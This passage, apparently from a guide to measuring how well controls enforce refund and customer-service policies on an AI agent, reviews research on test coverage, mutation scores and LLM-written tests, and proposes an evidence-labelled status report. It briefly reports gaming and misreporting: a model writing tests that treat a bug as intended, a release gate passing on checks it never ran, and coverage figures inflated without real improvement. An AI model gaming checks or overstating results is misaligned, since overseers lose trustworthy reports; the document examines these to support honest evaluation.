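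Suppose the shop adds a control that holds back every offer, whether in the chat, in emails or through the credit tool, until the customer has asked at least an open question of this kind. The control enforces R6 only on the lenient reading, so full enforcement is 25% to 30% weighted and 12.5% to 25% unweighted.

A control built for the strict reading would give 30% and 25% on both readings, because every offer it lets through is also acceptable on the lenient one. But if the managers chose the lenient reading, the control would be over-blocking, meaning it would refuse offers that the policy permits.

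When several requirements are ambiguous, the lower end of the range uses the least favourable reading of each one, and the upper end uses the most favourable. A low Cohen's kappa between reviewers is a good sign that a requirement needs both calculations. Narrowing the range requires deciding what the ambiguous requirements mean, not running more tests, because the range isn't a margin of error.

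### Whether test coverage predicts fault detection

The shop's claim that C1 enforces R1 depends on the quality of its tests. Teams often judge test quality by how much of the code the tests cover, but the evidence is mixed on whether tests with higher coverage detect more faults.

Much of the argument is about test suite size. Larger suites tend to cover more code and detect more faults, so coverage and fault detection could rise together even if coverage itself contributed nothing. To separate the effect of coverage from that of size, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They drew 1,000 suites of each size, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough, and measured the share of mutants each suite killed.

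They compared the results using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the suites rank in the same order by coverage as by mutants killed, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of the same size, it was always lower and typically moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

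Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than counting the statements that ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore suggest that requiring MC/DC for aircraft software may add cost without improving quality. Their evidence against this requirement is weak, because they measured a related kind of coverage and their random test suites rarely reached very high levels. Some earlier studies found that coverage only starts to matter at those levels.

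Mutants are also only a substitute for real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, used 357 real faults from five open-source programs. They found that test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after controlling for code coverage. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that this correlation was weak among suites of the same size, but that the suites with the highest mutation scores still detected significantly more real faults than random suites of equal size. In that study, fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of the mutants that a score counts may be irrelevant to real faults.

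Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, explain how a correlation can look weak when the relationship is strong. A suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score can't reach 1. If a share p of the suites detect the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is:

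r = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.80 if half of the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 if 90% do. Holding suite size fixed often pushes p towards 0 or 1. Only 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect one fault, but a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. At that suite size, the maximum was below 0.1 for 15% of the 231 real faults in the study, so even a perfect relationship would have looked very weak for those faults.

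Chen and colleagues also object that developers don't build a test suite by drawing 30 tests at random. In their experiment, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered new code or, in another version, killed a new mutant. Both kinds of suite detected more of the 231 faults than random suites of the same size. Choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until no code was left to cover, and using coverage first and then mutants worked best. The shop also wrote its MC/DC tests before it made mutants.

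This experiment is the most relevant to a team deciding which test to add next. But it used existing tests with expected results written by developers, so it doesn't show what happens when a language model writes the tests, which is now common.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied 101,123 tests that eleven models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Coverage was only weakly related to bug detection among suites from the same model, but strongly related between models, where decision coverage and the mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection and the number of tests mattered little. The comparison between models has only 13 data points, one per model, or two if the researchers ran the model both with and without reasoning.

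These results apply when the model wrote tests from a correct version of the code. When it used the buggy version, coverage no longer predicted whether its tests would find the bug. In one case, a method that compares pieces of text wrongly reported a difference between two copies of "abc" stored as different types. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. A model that wrote tests from C3's code might likewise require the 30 days to run from the "status date".

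Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had models write both the code and the tests. Test suites chosen for high coverage or a high mutation score made 32% to 39% of the faults produce a wrong output, but detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the expected results written into the tests were wrong. To get hard cases, the researchers discarded 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs that almost any test would have exposed, then kept the hardest fault for each task. The 1% to 2% is therefore a poor guide to how often such tests detect ordinary faults. The gap between the share of faults that produced a wrong output and the share detected is more informative, and it narrowed only slightly when the models wrote expected results from the task description instead of the code.

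For the shop, low test coverage is a good reason to write more tests, but high coverage is weak evidence that a control works. The expected result of each test should come from the written policy, and a person should check it.

### When the figure becomes a target

Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but makes a poor target. One reason is that it can be easy to raise. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a test suite can reach 100% code coverage without checking any results.

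A figure for enforcement is also easy to raise. The shop starts with weighted full enforcement of 25%.

| What the shop does | New figure |
|---|---|
| Removes R6 to R8 because they have no controls | 28% |
| Adds twenty trivial requirements with a weight of 1 and a control for each | 50% |
| Blocks every refund and every store credit | 65% |

The first change also raises the weighted figure for links from 90% to 100%. The last change raises enforcement the most but is by far the worst for customers. Reporting an over-blocking rate beside the coverage figure would show this problem.

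The shop can prevent the first two changes by settling the list before it starts counting, and it should settle the readings and the weights at the same time. Someone other than the engineers who build the controls should set the weights. If the list has to change later, the shop can publish the new figure for both the old and new lists.

If a test of R1 doesn't run, R1 should count as unproven and stay in the denominator. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine failures in which someone or something turned a weaker claim into a stronger one, including a release gate that passed software based on checks it had never run. In seven of the nine, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the mistake.

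Targets can still be useful. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that tests chosen to raise coverage are better than tests chosen at random. A target such as "close the open route for R2 by Friday" would use the results in the same way, and is much harder to meet without improving anything than "reach 50%".

### A sample report

A table with a row for each requirement makes most of these problems visible. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, offers a useful set of labels. A harness is the program that turns a model's replies into actions, and Joshi wrote 83 statements about how one should behave, then labelled each according to the evidence from Joshi's own harness:

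- **Tested** (56 statements): a test or live check existed and passed when Joshi recorded the evidence.
- **Believed** (12): the statement rests on reasoning, a single observation or incomplete tests.
- **Open** (15): the question is unresolved, or the statement proved false and nobody has fixed the problem yet.

A count of the labels can still mislead. Joshi grouped the statements into 30 decisions, and the main statement was Tested for 22 of them. But when Joshi applied a checklist with one item per decision, 11 items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. Eight of the failures were for decisions whose main statement was Tested, because an item failed if any tested part of it failed. Joshi did the scoring alone, so another reviewer might have reached different totals.

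The shop can avoid some of this by labelling each route separately. Its report might look like this:

| Requirement and reading | Routes | Evidence | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: the customer has passed verification and owns the order | Refunds and credits: C1 | 60 wrongful calls, 30 per tool, and no money moved | 1 Dec | Tested |
| R2: "above $200" excludes exactly $200, and store credit counts as a refund | Refunds: C2. Credits: none | C2 refused an unapproved $201 refund, but a $201 credit went through | 4 Dec | Refunds Tested, credits Open |
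| R3: 30 days from delivery; undecided for orders in two parcels | Refunds and credits: C3 | The agent could refund an order 45 days after delivery | 2 Dec | Open |
| R4: one refund per order, even for different goods | Refunds and credits: C4 | A second refund on the same test order went through | 2 Dec | Open |
| R5: any personal data about another customer | Chat: C5. Emails and refund notes: none | Chat tests passed, but none contained a postal address | 2 Dec | Chat Believed, the rest Open |
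| R6: strict and lenient readings, undecided | No control | 25 or 15 violations in 50 offers, depending on the reading | 30 Nov | Open |
| R7: a reason with every refusal | No control | None | – | Open |
| R8: courteous in every reply | No control | The agent complied in 198 of 200 runs, with only a prompt | 30 Nov | Open |

The shop could write above the table that its controls fully enforce one of the three grave requirements and none of the other five. It could add that C1 refused 3 of 150 permitted refunds, and name the model that produced the 198 courteous runs. If the managers still want a percentage, 25% with the weights printed beside it is the easiest to defend.

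The dates show which evidence may be out of date. If the shop updates its refund tool on December 5, the refund results for R1 and R2 come from software it no longer runs, so both should drop from Tested to Believed until somebody repeats the tests. Joshi used a similar rule for checklist runs. They could lower a label but never raise one, and a statement became Tested only through a test in the permanent suite.
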